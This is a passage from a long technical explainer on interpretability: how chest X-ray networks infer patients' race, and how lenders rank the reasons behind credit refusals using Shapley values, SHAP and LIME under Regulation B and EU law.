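Bone density was a plausible explanation because earlier studies had found denser bones in Black patients on average. Bone is bright on an X-ray, so the team capped the brightness of all pixels at 60% and trained new networks. These networks still identified Black patients with AUCs of 0.960 and 0.945, although the researchers concede that some bone may have remained visible.

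The researchers also split the images by level of detail. Any image is a sum of wave patterns, from broad shading to fine texture, and a filter can keep one end of this range and discard the other. Networks trained on the broad patterns alone did well until the filter left very few of those patterns. Networks trained on the fine texture alone did well even on images that the team's radiologists could not recognise as X-rays. Networks still predicted race better than chance from images shrunk to 4 by 4 pixels.

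Technicians often place a marker in the corner of an X-ray, and a network might have learned to predict race from it. To test this and other local cues, the team cut each image into a grid of nine patches. The study's preprint, *Reading Race* (Banerjee, Bhimireddy and colleagues, 2021), gives the results for telling White patients from others. Networks trained with any one patch blanked out had AUCs of 0.90 or 0.91. Networks trained on a single patch had AUCs of 0.87 or 0.88 for patches in the top row, about 0.81 for the middle row, and 0.60 to 0.75 for the bottom row. The published article describes single patches as almost as good as the whole image "in most cases", but in the preprint's figures this is true only of the top row.

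| Change to the X-rays | New network trained on them? | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Brightness capped, to hide bone | yes | 0.945 and 0.960 |
| Resolution of 160 × 160 pixels or more | yes | above 0.95 |
| One of nine patches blanked | yes | 0.90–0.91 |
| Only one of nine patches kept | yes | 0.60–0.88 |
| Noise added | no | 0.74–0.80 |
| Image blurred | no | 0.64–0.72 |
| Region highlighted by a heatmap covered | no | 0.67 or more |

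### Why it matters whether the network is retrained

Most of the high AUCs in the table come from new networks trained on altered images. The original networks did clearly worse on altered images. Training a new network shows what information the altered images still contain, though the new network may use cues that the original did not. Testing the original network on altered images shows how well it performs without the missing part. But it was not trained on such images, so a blank rectangle over the chest may disrupt its predictions even if nothing important lies underneath.

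In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) measured how large this confusion can be. They used a network that classified 76.68% of ordinary photographs correctly. When they replaced a random 90% of the pixels in each photograph with the average colour, its accuracy fell to 0.5%. A new network trained on photographs altered in the same way reached 63.53%. Most of the information had survived, so most of the first network's drop in accuracy came from the unfamiliar look of the images.

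They used this idea to build a test of attribution methods called remove-and-retrain. A method ranks the pixels of every image by importance, and the researchers replace the top-ranked pixels in the training and test images. They then train a new network from scratch and measure how far its accuracy falls. A good ranking should reduce accuracy more than a random one. The plain gradient, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation did worse than random. Two methods did far better by measuring how large or how variable the attributions are across 15 noisy copies of an image.

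Redundancy is a problem for this test too. When two pixels carry the same information, a method gets no credit for correctly ranking one of them first while the other remains. Hooker and colleagues therefore remove pixels in stages and look for a sudden drop in accuracy. The retrained network is also not the one that produced the ranking. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) argues that the results depend partly on the structure of the data, regardless of the quality of the model or the attribution method, and advises against ranking methods by this test alone.

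The patch experiment on X-rays is remove-and-retrain with regions instead of pixels. It shows that almost every part of a chest X-ray contains some information about race, but not which parts a network trained on whole X-rays relies on. The heatmap experiment tests this more directly, and the AUC fell, in the worst case to 0.67. However, the team covered the smallest rectangle that included every highlighted pixel, which may be a large part of the chest. The AUC may have fallen because the rectangle hid information the network was using, or because the rectangle itself disrupted its predictions.

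### Shades of grey, machine settings and tubes

Later studies found several things that carry some of the information about race. In *Ability of artificial intelligence to identify self-reported race in chest x-ray*, Burns, Zaiman and colleagues (2023) gave their models only the share of pixels with each shade of grey, without the pixels' positions. Using almost 300,000 X-rays, they report an AUC of 0.77 for telling Black patients from all other patients.

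That figure may be too high. It comes from a tree-based model for which Burns and colleagues report an accuracy of 68.5%, but about 75% of the images came from patients who were not Black, so always answering "not Black" would have been more accurate. The model's accuracy and AUC were probably swapped, which would make its AUC about 0.69. A neural network on the same task had an accuracy of 77.0% and an AUC of 0.68. Either way, shades of grey predict race better than chance but much worse than whole images do. Burns and colleagues caution that the counts still reflect body build, and that networks trained on whole images may not use them.

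*Acquisition parameters influence AI recognition of race in chest x-rays* (Lotter, 2024) used the Boston and Stanford collections to show that the settings for taking and processing an X-ray also influence a network's predictions of race. This partly reflects biases in the original hospital data. *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness* (Sutariya and Petersen, 2026) lists the view, which is the direction from which the machine images the chest, among the major contributors that Lotter found. The view often depends on whether the patient can stand.

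Lotter also used the finding to reduce underdiagnosis, which *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs* defines as falsely declaring a patient healthy. Earlier work had found that models underdiagnosed Black patients more often. According to *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models* (Lotfinia, Truhn and colleagues, 2026), Lotter used a separate decision threshold for each X-ray view. The thresholds ignored race but narrowed the difference in underdiagnosis between racial groups.

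Gichoya and colleagues had seemingly ruled out the X-ray equipment as the explanation, because their networks predicted race about as well when trained on X-rays from a single type of machine or a single hospital location. Burns and colleagues later held fixed the scanner model, voltage and exposure, and networks that received whole images still had an AUC of 0.99.

These results are compatible if the settings and the body are redundant sources, like the two inputs of max(*a*, *b*). When the settings are held constant, a network can still predict race from the body. The single-equipment checks therefore show that a network can predict race without differences between machines, but a network trained on X-rays from many machines may still use those differences. Burns and colleagues also did not list the view among the things they held fixed. In one of their own checks, Gichoya and colleagues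 found that their network did worse, though still better than chance, on digitised copies of the Stanford X-rays, which fits Lotter's result. Here too, the network may have done worse partly because the images were unfamiliar.

A more recent approach asks a language model to put the differences into words. Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RadDiff*, trained a classifier on 15,000 X-rays, with 5,000 each from White, Asian and Black patients. They kept the images that it classified as White or Asian with more than 95% confidence. Their program takes 20 images at a time from each group, and a language model proposes differences between them. A second model then scores how well each proposal *c* fits every image *x* in the full groups *A* and *B*, and the program ranks the proposals by the difference between the average scores:

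$$s_c = \operatorname{mean}_{x \in A} v(x, c) - \operatorname{mean}_{x \in B} v(x, c)$$

Many of the top differences concerned treatment. The White group more often had implanted ports whose tubes ended where a large vein enters the heart, and breathing tubes that ended about 3.5 cm above the fork of the windpipe. For the Asian group, seven of the top ten descriptions described normal findings, such as well-expanded lungs. Shen and colleagues conclude that race prediction depends largely on such non-biological cues.

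The evidence for that conclusion is weak. As with the measured differences between men's and women's retinas, the classifier may not use the differences that the program lists. The team did not test this by editing X-rays. On a set of comparisons with known answers, the program's top description was correct 47% of the time. Looking healthy cannot be the main cue, because Gichoya and colleagues' networks had AUCs above 0.9 among patients with no disease on their X-rays. Tubes and ports, which have names, unlike most learned features, are still good candidates for testing.

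### Whether a diagnostic model uses race

Researchers trained the networks described so far to predict race, but hospitals are more interested in networks that detect disease. Banerjee and colleagues took a network trained only for diagnosis, replaced its last layer, and trained only the new layer to predict race. The resulting network identified Black patients with an AUC of 0.86.

The new last layer is a linear probe, which multiplies each number in the embedding by a weight and adds up the results, so it can detect only information that a weighted sum can capture. The network could use such information about race as a shortcut, meaning an input pattern that gives right answers on the available data for reasons unrelated to the task. For instance, if a disease were more common in one group in the training data, recognising the group would help to predict the disease.

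But networks also pick up information that is useless for their task. Sutariya and Petersen cite work by Glocker and colleagues, who found about as much information about race in a network trained only on everyday photographs as in networks trained to diagnose disease from X-rays, so diagnostic training had evidently added little.

Sutariya and Petersen tried to reduce the racial information in chest X-rays by cropping them to a box around the lungs. They trained diagnostic networks on the Boston X-rays and probed the networks for race. On the Stanford X-rays, cropping lowered the probe's AUC from 0.623 to 0.593 and the diagnostic AUC only from 0.742 to 0.738. On the Boston X-rays, the probe did no worse after cropping. Blacking out everything beyond the lungs and a margin around them lowered the probe's AUC on the Stanford X-rays further, to 0.566, but also lowered the diagnostic AUC to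 0.696. The small effect of cropping is unsurprising, because the racial information is spread so widely.

In *Encoding Versus Linear Use of Patient Characteristics in Chest X-Ray Foundation Models*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested directly whether diagnosis depends on such information. They used 230,697 X-rays from the Boston collection and six foundation models, which are networks trained on large datasets for reuse in many tasks. A frozen model converted each X-ray into an embedding, from which a linear classifier predicted findings such as fluid around the lungs.

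They then removed one patient characteristic at a time. For a characteristic with two values, such as Black or White, this essentially means taking each number *x* in the embedding and subtracting its average among patients in the same group *g*:

$$\tilde{x} = x - \bar{x}_g$$

After the subtraction, both groups have the same average in every embedding dimension, so a linear probe can barely distinguish them. Kim and colleagues trained a new diagnostic classifier on the altered embeddings and measured the drop in AUC.

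| Characteristic | AUC of linear probe | Diagnostic AUC lost after removal |
|---|---|---|
| Sex | 0.942 | less than 0.001 |
| Race (Black or White) | 0.83 | 0.0015 |
| Heart failure | 0.774 | 0.018 |

Heart failure was harder for a probe to read than race, but removing it reduced the classifier's performance 12 times as much. This is probably because heart failure enlarges the heart and causes fluid to build up, and both are findings the classifier has to predict. Across 24 characteristics, the strength of the statistical link between characteristic and finding explained about half of the variation in the drop in performance. How easily a probe could read the characteristic explained less than one additional percentage point.

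Because the loss was only 0.0015, a classifier can do almost as well without the linear trace of race. The original classifier may still have given race weight, since the new one could switch to other information that overlaps with it. Overlap can also make the separate losses overstate the combined contribution of several characteristics. Removing heart failure, atrial fibrillation and age together led to a loss of 0.026, about 44% less than the sum of the three separate losses. As with min(*a*, *b*), the separate removals counted some of the same contribution more than once, because subtracting one characteristic removes part of the others.

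Linear removal can also leave much of the information about a patient's group in the embedding. Suppose one number in the embedding is either 2 or 4 for patients in group A and always 1 for patients in group B, so the averages are 3 and 1. Subtracting each group's average leaves −1 or 1 in group A and 0 in group B. Both groups now average 0, and a linear probe does no better than guessing. But the absolute value is 1 for everyone in group A and 0 for everyone in group B, so two rectifier units, like those that compute |*a* − *b*|, can tell the groups apart perfectly.

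Something similar happens in real embeddings. After the linear removal, a small neural network could still predict race with an AUC of 0.91, higher than the linear probe's 0.83 before the removal. A linear diagnostic classifier can make little use of these nonlinear traces, but a classifier with more layers could use them, and so could a model that a hospital retrains as a whole. Kim and colleagues checked five characteristics with a removal method that also catches some nonlinear traces. Race and sex again mattered least, with a small remaining effect about a fifth that of heart failure.

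*Demographic Encoding is Not Exposure* (2026) examined three models from which a linear probe could predict race with AUCs of 0.68 to 0.78 on the Stanford X-rays. Patients whose age, race or sex was easier to predict from the models were no more vulnerable to leaks of private information.

Removing race also did not make the diagnoses more equal. In Kim and colleagues' six models, the average difference in AUC between the best-served and worst-served racial groups was 0.071 before and 0.070 after. Some of that difference may be noise. Lotfinia and colleagues point out that the gap between the best and worst of several groups is above zero by chance even when a model serves them equally well.

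Lotfinia and colleagues tested 117 diagnostic models at each of two hospitals and found no statistically significant racial difference in AUC within either hospital. At one hospital, however, 107 of the models had significantly different false alarm rates between racial groups, typically by 12 false alarms per 100 X-rays without the disease. At the other, 54 did, typically by 6. AUC depends only on how a model ranks patients within a group, so two groups can have the same AUC even if one gets higher scores throughout. A single threshold for everyone then produces more false alarms in that group. A hospital could correct this by adjusting the threshold, without finding where in the X-ray the information about race lies.

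## Explaining a refusal of credit

A lender's model is easier to explain than an image model in one respect, because its input variables, such as income and debt, have names. But in the United States, a lender must also be able to say which variables were the main reasons for a refusal, so it has to rank them. Two sound methods can rank the same variables differently, and the ranking can also change if the model is retrained with only the random numbers changed.

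### The duty to give reasons

The duty to explain dates from 1976 amendments to the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, as *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) recounts, and a rule called Regulation B sets out the details. A lender that refuses credit must give specific reasons or tell the applicant how to get them. Saying that the applicant missed the passing score is not enough. A government circular printed in the Federal Register (2022) gives two main purposes for the duty. Lenders who know they must explain their decisions are less likely to discriminate, and applicants who know the reasons can correct errors or improve their credit.

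The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) administers Regulation B. Its official commentary, *Comment for 1002.9*, requires the lender's reasons for refusing credit to be factors that its system actually scored, and the lender may not leave out a principal reason. Listing more than four reasons is unlikely to help the applicant. The lender need not explain how a factor counted against the applicant, so "length of residence" is enough as a reason.

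The commentary also describes two acceptable ways of choosing the reasons. Both compare the applicant's points on each factor with the average points of a reference group, and pick the factors with the largest shortfalls. The reference group is either the applicants who scored at or just above the pass mark or all applicants. The two methods date from 1985, according to *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (2019).

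They can disagree even about the simple scorecard 3*a* + 2*b*, where *a* is years in the job and *b* is the number of loans repaid. Suppose the pass mark is 20, and an applicant has been in the job for two years and has repaid three loans.

| | Points for years in job | Points for loans repaid | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refused applicant | 6 | 6 | 12 |
| Average of applicants who just passed | 12 | 8 | 20 |
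| Average of all applicants | 9 | 12 | 21 |

Compared with people who just passed, the applicant is 6 points short on years in the job and 2 points short on loans. Compared with all applicants, the shortfalls are 3 and 6, so loans become the larger one. The notice would list both variables when there are only two, but with 30, the choice of reference group can determine which four it lists.

### Shapley values

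A scorecard at least has separate points for each variable. When variables interact, there are no separate points to compare, so the output has to be divided among the variables in some other way, usually with the Shapley value. The mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed it in 1953 for dividing the proceeds of cooperation among players.

Suppose a model estimates the risk that an applicant will not repay, and the lender refuses anyone with a risk above 0.60. The refused applicant has a risk of 0.80, and a reference applicant has a risk of 0.20. We can start from the reference applicant and switch income, debt or both to the refused applicant's values:

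| Variables set to the refused applicant's values | Risk |
|---|---|
| Neither | 0.20 |
| Income | 0.30 |
| Debt | 0.40 |
| Both | 0.80 |

If we switch income first, it adds 0.10, and debt then adds 0.50. If we switch debt first, it adds 0.20, and income then adds 0.40. The Shapley value of a variable is the average of what it adds over all possible orders. Income therefore gets (0.10 + 0.40)/2 = 0.25, and debt gets (0.50 + 0.20)/2 = 0.35. For *n* variables, with *v*(*S*) as the output when the variables in the set *S* have the applicant's values, the formula is

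$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

*N* is the set of all variables, and the fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the variables in *S* come before variable *i*.

Shapley values satisfy completeness, so here they add up to 0.60, the difference between the two applicants' risks. In *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, Lundberg and Lee (2017) made them the basis of SHAP, now a widely used set of methods for explaining individual predictions. They showed that Shapley values are the only additive division with three properties: it satisfies completeness, it gives a missing variable zero, and it does not lower a variable's attribution if the model changes so that the variable adds at least as much in every combination as before.

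Despite that uniqueness, the numbers depend on the reference applicant as well as the model. A different reference applicant might earn more than the first but also owe more, and again have a risk of 0.20. Changing only income to the refused applicant's value now gives a risk of 0.50, and changing only debt gives 0.30. Income adds 0.30 if it is changed first and 0.50 if it is changed second, so it gets the average, 0.40, and debt gets 0.20. Income has replaced debt as the main reason for the refusal, although the refused applicant and the model have not changed.

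SHAP usually averages over many reference cases. If half of them resemble the first reference applicant and half the second, income gets 0.325 and debt 0.275. Debt gets the larger value only when more than two-thirds resemble the first.

Comparing a refused applicant with somebody the lender would accept seems natural, but many accepted applicants could serve as the reference, including both of those in the example. *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition* (2022) makes this kind of comparison, and *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (2026) takes its references from real applicants who scored in a passing band. The 2026 paper tries two ways of choosing among them and acknowledges that neither follows from Shapley's rule.

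That paper also groups the variables into six blocks, so an exact calculation needs only 2<sup>6</sup> = 64 runs of the model for each reference. But a block may be too broad for a notice. If the block for credit cards and similar borrowing has a large attribution, the cause could be a high balance, a low limit or a high ratio of balance to limit. Calculating values for the separate variables and adding them up does not solve this, because the sum generally differs from the block's value.

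### Estimating the values

Thirty variables form more than a billion combinations. *Robustness and Usefulness in AI Explanation Methods* (2022) notes that exact calculation is NP-hard in general, which means that no known method is fast for every model. SHAP therefore has several versions. *Coalitional strategies for efficient individual prediction explanation* (2021) lists one for linear models, one for models built from decision trees (TreeSHAP) and one for neural networks. Another version, Kernel SHAP, works with any model.

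Kernel SHAP runs the model on a sample of the combinations and fits an additive formula to the outputs. The formula starts from the reference output and adds a fixed amount for each variable that has the applicant's value. It must match the model's output exactly when none or all of the variables have the applicant's values, and come as close as possible for the other sampled combinations. These are weighted so that the fixed amounts approach the Shapley values as the sample grows.

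In the first example, the formula starts at 0.20 and adds 0.25 for low income and 0.35 for high debt. It predicts 0.45 for low income alone and 0.55 for high debt alone, but the true risks are 0.30 and 0.40. Both predictions are 0.15 too high, and no other additive formula that matches the risks for "none" and "all" does better. Two separate numbers can't represent the model's most important property here, which is that low income and high debt are much worse together than apart.

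A second choice is how to fill in the variables that have not yet been set to the applicant's values. Independent replacement draws each value from the reference data without regard to the applicant's other values. This can create people who could not exist, such as someone whose monthly loan payments exceed their income. The training data contains no such cases, so the model's outputs for them may be arbitrary. Conditional replacement draws only values that are consistent with those already set. This keeps the cases realistic, but the method can then attribute part of the refusal to a variable that the model ignores.

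Conditional replacement can attribute part of a model's output to a column the model ignores. Suppose that two columns are identical and that the model returns the second and ignores the first. Both columns average 0 in the data, and the applicant has a 1 in each. With independent replacement, the first column gets 0 and the second gets 1. With conditional replacement, knowing that one column is 1 implies that the other is too. Either column alone therefore raises the expected output from 0 to 1, so they split the increase equally and each gets 0.5.

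*An unexpected unity among methods for interpreting model predictions* (2016), a forerunner of SHAP, defined the values by conditional expectation. Kernel SHAP then treated the variables as independent to make the calculation practical. The choice matters legally for a lender in the United States because the reasons it gives for a refusal must be factors that the system actually scored. Conditional replacement could lead the lender to name a factor that the system did not score. Independent replacement avoids this, but it explains the refusal using hypothetical applicants who could not exist.

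LIME, an older method, fits a linear formula only near the applicant. It creates many altered copies *z* of the applicant, runs the model *f* on each, and finds the weights *w* that minimise

$$\sum_z \pi(z)\Bigl(f(z) - w_0 - \sum_i w_i z_i\Bigr)^2$$

where π(*z*) gives more influence to copies that are closer to the applicant. *The Need for Standardized Explainability* (2020) describes LIME and SHAP as two ways of fitting the same kind of additive formula, one by ordinary regression and the other by Shapley's rule.

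LIME's explanation depends on which copies count as close to the case being explained. In the earlier saturation example, the output equals *x* up to 1 and then stays at 1. Suppose the case is *x* = 2. With copies at 1.5, 2 and 2.5, the output is always 1, so the fitted slope is zero and the variable appears irrelevant. With equally weighted copies at 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4, the slope is 0.2, so the variable appears to matter.

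### When methods disagree

Some disagreement between methods is harmless because they measure different things, and anyone who knows which measure they want can pick the right method. For the scorecard, LIME measures how fast the score changes with each variable, so it recovers the weights 3 and 2 and ranks years in the job first. Shapley values measure how much each variable contributed to the gap between the applicant's score and a typical applicant's, so they can attribute the whole shortfall to repaid loans, as in the earlier comparison.

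Practitioners often do not know which explanation of a model's output to trust. Krishna and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed data scientists and found that 84% of them ran into disagreeing explanations in their daily work. They developed measures of disagreement and called for principled ways to tell which explanation is reliable. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) made agreement between explanation methods part of a model's training objective. A lender using such a model would less often have to choose between conflicting reasons for a refusal, but two methods can agree and both misdescribe the model.

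More recent work has found that tests of whether an explanation is faithful also give conflicting results. *Navigating Disagreement*, published in November 2026, applies this to credit notices and argues that both purposes of a notice affect what counts as an accurate reason. The two purposes can require different reasons. An applicant who hopes to be accepted next time needs to know which changes would alter the decision, while someone looking for discrimination needs to know whether the model relies on, say, the applicant's postcode, even if the applicant cannot move house.

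### Equally accurate models

The explanation can also depend on which model the lender trained, since the lender could usually have trained a different one that predicts just as well. *Selecting for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2025) describes a 2020 study of two credit models that gave identical predictions for every case in the data. Gender influenced one model, while the other relied on variables such as income and tax history. This can happen when variables carry the same information, as with the two identical columns.

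Equally accurate models can also reach different decisions. Two models that are each wrong about 10% of applicants can give different decisions for as many as 20%, because they may be wrong about different people. The legal doctrine of disparate impact covers policies that harm one group more than another without any intent to discriminate. *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?* (2024) argues that, under this doctrine, a rejected applicant could win a case by producing an equally accurate model with a smaller gap between men and women.

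In April 2026 the CFPB amended Regulation B on the view that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act does not cover unintentional disparate impact. The Fair Housing Act and state laws on disparate impact are unchanged, according to KPMG (2026). In its *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026), the National Fair Housing Alliance asks a federal court to overturn the amendment.

Many lenders use boosted trees, which are sums of small decision trees trained one at a time, each to correct the errors left by those before it. If two correlated variables, such as income and debt, carry much the same information, the first tree may use income because it reduces the error slightly more. Income then accounts for most of what the two share, so later trees are less likely to use debt. A slightly different random sample of the data could have led the first tree to use debt instead.

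Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, worked out how large this advantage should be. In an idealised model, the trees use the first variable 1/(1 − *ρ*²) times as often as a variable whose correlation with it is *ρ*. They then measured the ratio in real boosted trees trained on artificial data:

| Correlation | Idealised ratio | Measured, one split per tree | Measured, up to three levels of splits |
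|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.33 | 1.32 | 1.26 |
| 0.9 | 5.26 | 1.99 | 1.30 |
| 0.95 | 10.26 | 2.16 | 1.32 |

The head start exists, but at high correlations it is far smaller than the formula predicts. Other kinds of model treat correlated variables differently. The lasso, a form of linear regression that sets many weights to zero, tends to keep one of several correlated variables and drop the rest. A random forest trains its trees separately instead of in sequence, so differences between interchangeable variables shrink as the number of trees grows.

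### Why no ranking has all three properties

Caraker and colleagues also proved a general limit on rankings. They define three properties that one might want:

- A ranking is *faithful* to a model if it puts variable *j* above variable *k* whenever *j* has the larger attribution in that model.
- It is *stable* if the same ranking holds for every model that retraining might produce.
- It is *complete* if it orders every pair of variables, with no ties. This has nothing to do with completeness in the earlier sense, where attributions add up to a difference in output.

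Suppose that income has a larger attribution than debt in some retrained models and a smaller one in others. Suppose also that some ranking is complete, stable and faithful. Because it is complete, it must put one of the two first, say income. Because it is stable, it must then put income first for every model. But to be faithful to the models in which debt has the larger attribution, it must put debt first, which is a contradiction. The same argument, with income and debt exchanged, rules out a ranking that puts debt first. Caraker and colleagues checked the proof by computer in the language Lean.

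The theorem about attributions that satisfy completeness concerns a single fixed model, whereas this one concerns what happens across models. It holds for any way of calculating attributions. It is also very simple and follows almost entirely from the assumption that retraining reverses the order of the two variables. Its practical importance therefore depends on how often that happens. Correlated variables must also be about equally important for the order to reverse, or the same one will rank higher every time.

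To find out how common reversals are, Caraker and colleagues trained 20 boosted-tree models on each of 77 public datasets, changing only the random seed, the number from which a computer generates its random choices. They ranked variables by the average size of their SHAP values. In 52 of the datasets (68%), at least one pair of correlated variables changed places in at least three of the 20 models.

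The 68% figure includes every dataset with at least one unstable pair, even if both variables in the pair are unimportant. Larger datasets have many more pairs, and the share with an unstable pair rises from 35% among datasets with fewer than 20 variables to 93% among those with 20 or more. But 20 models are too few to detect every unstable pair, so the paper gives 68% as a lower bound.

The results on credit data are mixed. The paper opens with an illustrative example in which income and the debt-to-income ratio swap places in order of importance in about half of 20 retrainings. In an artificial dataset where those two variables had a correlation of 0.99, the order changed in only 8% of models. In a German dataset of 1,000 loans, the applicant's type of job and whether they had a telephone changed places in 40% of models, but there were only five models. In data on 32,581 loans from Lending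 Club, an American lender, three pairs of variables were correlated, but their order was stable because one variable in each pair was clearly more important.

These rankings describe a model's behaviour over many applicants, whereas a notice concerns one person. Caraker and colleagues also simulated individual refusals. They created 10,000 loan applications with eight variables, five of them correlated kinds of income such as salary and bonus, and trained 25 models. For 43% of the 6,602 refused applicants, the top reason differed between models. The most common change was between salary and bonus. A lender could avoid many of these changes by writing "income", but that is acceptable only if income as a whole was the reason.

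An investigator who checks for discrimination has the same problem as the lender. If postcode closely tracks race, and is correlated with an income variable that is about equally important, postcode may rank above income in one copy of a model and below it in the next. The result of an audit can then depend on which copy the investigator checks.

### Averaging over models

The remedy that Caraker and colleagues propose is to train many models, average each variable's attributions across them, and report a tie when the difference between two averages is too small to trust. If the gap between two variables' attributions averages Δ across models, with a standard deviation of σ, then the chance that an average over *M* models puts them in the wrong order is approximately

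$$\Phi\!\left(-\frac{\Delta\sqrt{M}}{\sigma}\right)$$

where Φ(*z*) is again the share of a standard bell curve below *z*. When Δ is half of σ, a single model gets the order wrong 31% of the time, and an average over 25 models less than 1% of the time. When Δ is zero, the chance is 50% however many models there are, so a tie is the only stable answer.

On artificial data, averaging over 25 models reduced the rate of reversals among correlated variables from 16–19% to 3–4%. Another approach, which leaves two variables unranked when their margins of error overlap, had even fewer reversals, partly because it ranked only about 22 of 40 pairs.

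Ranking very similar variables reliably requires averaging over more models. In a dataset on breast tumours, the largest perimeter and the largest area of the cell nuclei have a correlation of 0.98. Their order differed between single models 45% of the time, and still differed between averages over 25 models 30% of the time. By the paper's formula, reducing this to 5% takes about 120 models. But the paper reports no reversals with 50 models, probably because the experiment had only 50, so there was only one average of 50 and nothing to compare it with. Its finding that averaging made every top reason stable in the loan simulation apparently has the same weakness, since there were only 25 models to average.

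Switching to conditional replacement does not remove the problem. Caraker and colleagues proved that the same limit holds when two variables have equal effects on the outcome and play symmetrical causal roles. Their experiments on this point are less informative because, as they acknowledge, the software they used only approximates the relevant values.

The evidence for neural networks is much thinner than for boosted trees. The survey of 77 datasets used only boosted trees. Caraker and colleagues calculated SHAP values for networks only on the breast tumour data, where 87% of pairs were unstable across 20 networks, compared with 37% for boosted trees. Some of this instability could have come from Kernel SHAP, which estimates attributions from samples. But when they explained one fixed network 20 times with different samples, only 11% of pairs were unstable, so most of the instability came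 from retraining. Testing every tree model on the same cases, rather than different ones, reduced the figure for trees from 37% to 23%. They also trained DistilBERT, a small language model, on the same task with five random seeds, and ranked the words of test sentences by the network's attention weights. Of the pairs of neighbouring words, 14.5% were unstable, compared with 88% when they added random noise to the network's parameters instead. However, attention weights are not SHAP values, and they call this evidence preliminary. The proof applies to networks whenever retraining reverses the order of a pair, but how often that happens in the networks lenders use is still unknown.

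### Whether averaging suits a legal notice

Caraker and colleagues recommend using the averaged ranking for refusal notices. A lender might then give income and debt jointly as the main reasons. They argue that this is more honest than giving a reason that depends on a random seed.

The legal case for averaging explanations over 25 models is weaker than Caraker and colleagues suggest. Regulation B requires reasons that describe the factors the lender actually scored, and the lender scored the applicant with one model. A ranking of factors from that model can be faithful and complete, and the rule does not require the ranking to stay the same after retraining. Averaging over 25 models includes 24 that had no part in the refusal. If the lender's model relied mostly on debt, a notice that cites income and debt equally describes the decision less accurately, even though it describes the typical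 model better. Caraker and colleagues themselves advise people who need to explain one particular model to report its own SHAP values with a warning about instability.

How much a tie matters also depends on the law. Regulation B's commentary does not require reasons to be listed in a particular order, so a tie between the first and second does no harm if the notice lists both. A tie for fourth place is more of a problem, because the way it is broken may determine whether the applicant learns about a factor at all. The Fair Credit Reporting Act requires lenders who used a credit score to disclose, in order of importance, the key factors that lowered it, which is harder to do when factors tie.

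### Rules for models that lenders cannot explain

The CFPB has addressed complex models in two circulars. In Circular 2022-03, published in the Federal Register, it stated that lenders may not use a model so complex that they cannot give specific and accurate reasons for refusing credit, and that not understanding their own model is no defence. In a footnote, it added that methods that explain a model after training only approximate it, and that lenders must be able to check how accurate the approximation is, which may be impossible for models that are hard to interpret. Some researchers go further and argue that lenders should use only simple models.

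A lender can measure the sampling error of Kernel SHAP by running it again with more samples. In the test on a fixed network, using 200 reference cases instead of 50 reduced the share of unstable pairs from 11% to 4%. But no check can show which of the two reference applicants was the right one, because the attributions are correct for both.

Under Circular 2023-03 (CFPB, 2024), lenders may not tick the nearest item on the agency's sample checklist of common reasons for refusing credit if it is not the real reason. For example, if a model refused someone because of their profession, "insufficient projected income" would probably not be specific enough, even if the lender believed that the profession predicted income. Similarly, a lender that cut a customer's credit limit because of where they shopped would probably have to say more than "purchasing history".

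The CFPB withdrew 67 guidance documents, including both circulars, on 12 May 2025. In its notice, *Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions; Withdrawal* (2025), the agency called the withdrawal "not necessarily final" and said that it would not enforce or rely on the documents during a review. It said that many of them had misread the law, but did not say this about either circular. A summary of the notice by the NCLC, a consumer law group, likewise finds no objection in it to the content of any particular document.

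The withdrawal did not change lenders' legal duties, because the circulars were statements of policy and created none. The statute, Regulation B and the official commentary still require specific and accurate reasons, and none of them exempts complex models. But lenders no longer have the agency's explicit statement that a model's complexity does not excuse them from giving those reasons, and the agency has said it is reducing enforcement. State authorities and other federal regulators can still act.

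European data protection law instead entitles people refused a contract after an automated credit check to meaningful information about the logic involved. The EU's Court of Justice interpreted this right in February 2025 in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (case C-203/22), which began when a mobile phone company refused a customer after such a check. The court held that the company responsible must explain, in a form the person can understand, the procedure and principles by which it actually used their data to reach the result. Neither a complicated formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough. If the company objects that the information is a trade secret, it must give the information to a court or a data protection authority, which decides how much the person may see.

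The court suggested that it might be enough to tell people to what extent a change in their data would have led to a different result. In the example with income and debt, this answer does not depend on which variable ranks first. The lender refuses applicants with a risk above 0.60. Changing only the debt to that of one reference applicant lowers the risk to 0.30, and changing only the income lowers it to 0.40. With the other reference applicant, the risks are 0.50 and 0.30. The two references produce opposite rankings, but any of these changes would have led to acceptance.

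This kind of explanation is called counterfactual. *The Hidden Assumptions* contrasts the precision of counterfactuals with the looser American idea of principal reasons. The lender must still choose which changes to mention, and the advice may stop working once the lender retrains its model. A counterfactual may also describe a change that nobody could make in isolation, since a person who earns more usually also has a lower debt-to-income ratio.

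Under Article 86 of the EU's AI Act, people significantly affected by a decision based on a high-risk AI system also have a right to ask for a clear explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. Most systems that assess people's creditworthiness count as high-risk. Under the act as passed in 2024, the article applies from 2 August 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing the rules that define which systems are high-risk. Article 86 is in a different chapter, so postponing those rules would make it unclear what the article covers in the meantime. The article also applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right, so the 2025 ruling may matter more for fully automated refusals.

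## Two models with the same attributions and opposite behaviour

An attribution is not enough to tell whether a small change in an input would raise the output, even when everyone agrees on the model, the method and the reference input. If low income accounts for most of the gap between a refused applicant's score and a typical one, earning a little more still might not raise the score. Three small models with a single input variable, *x*, show why.

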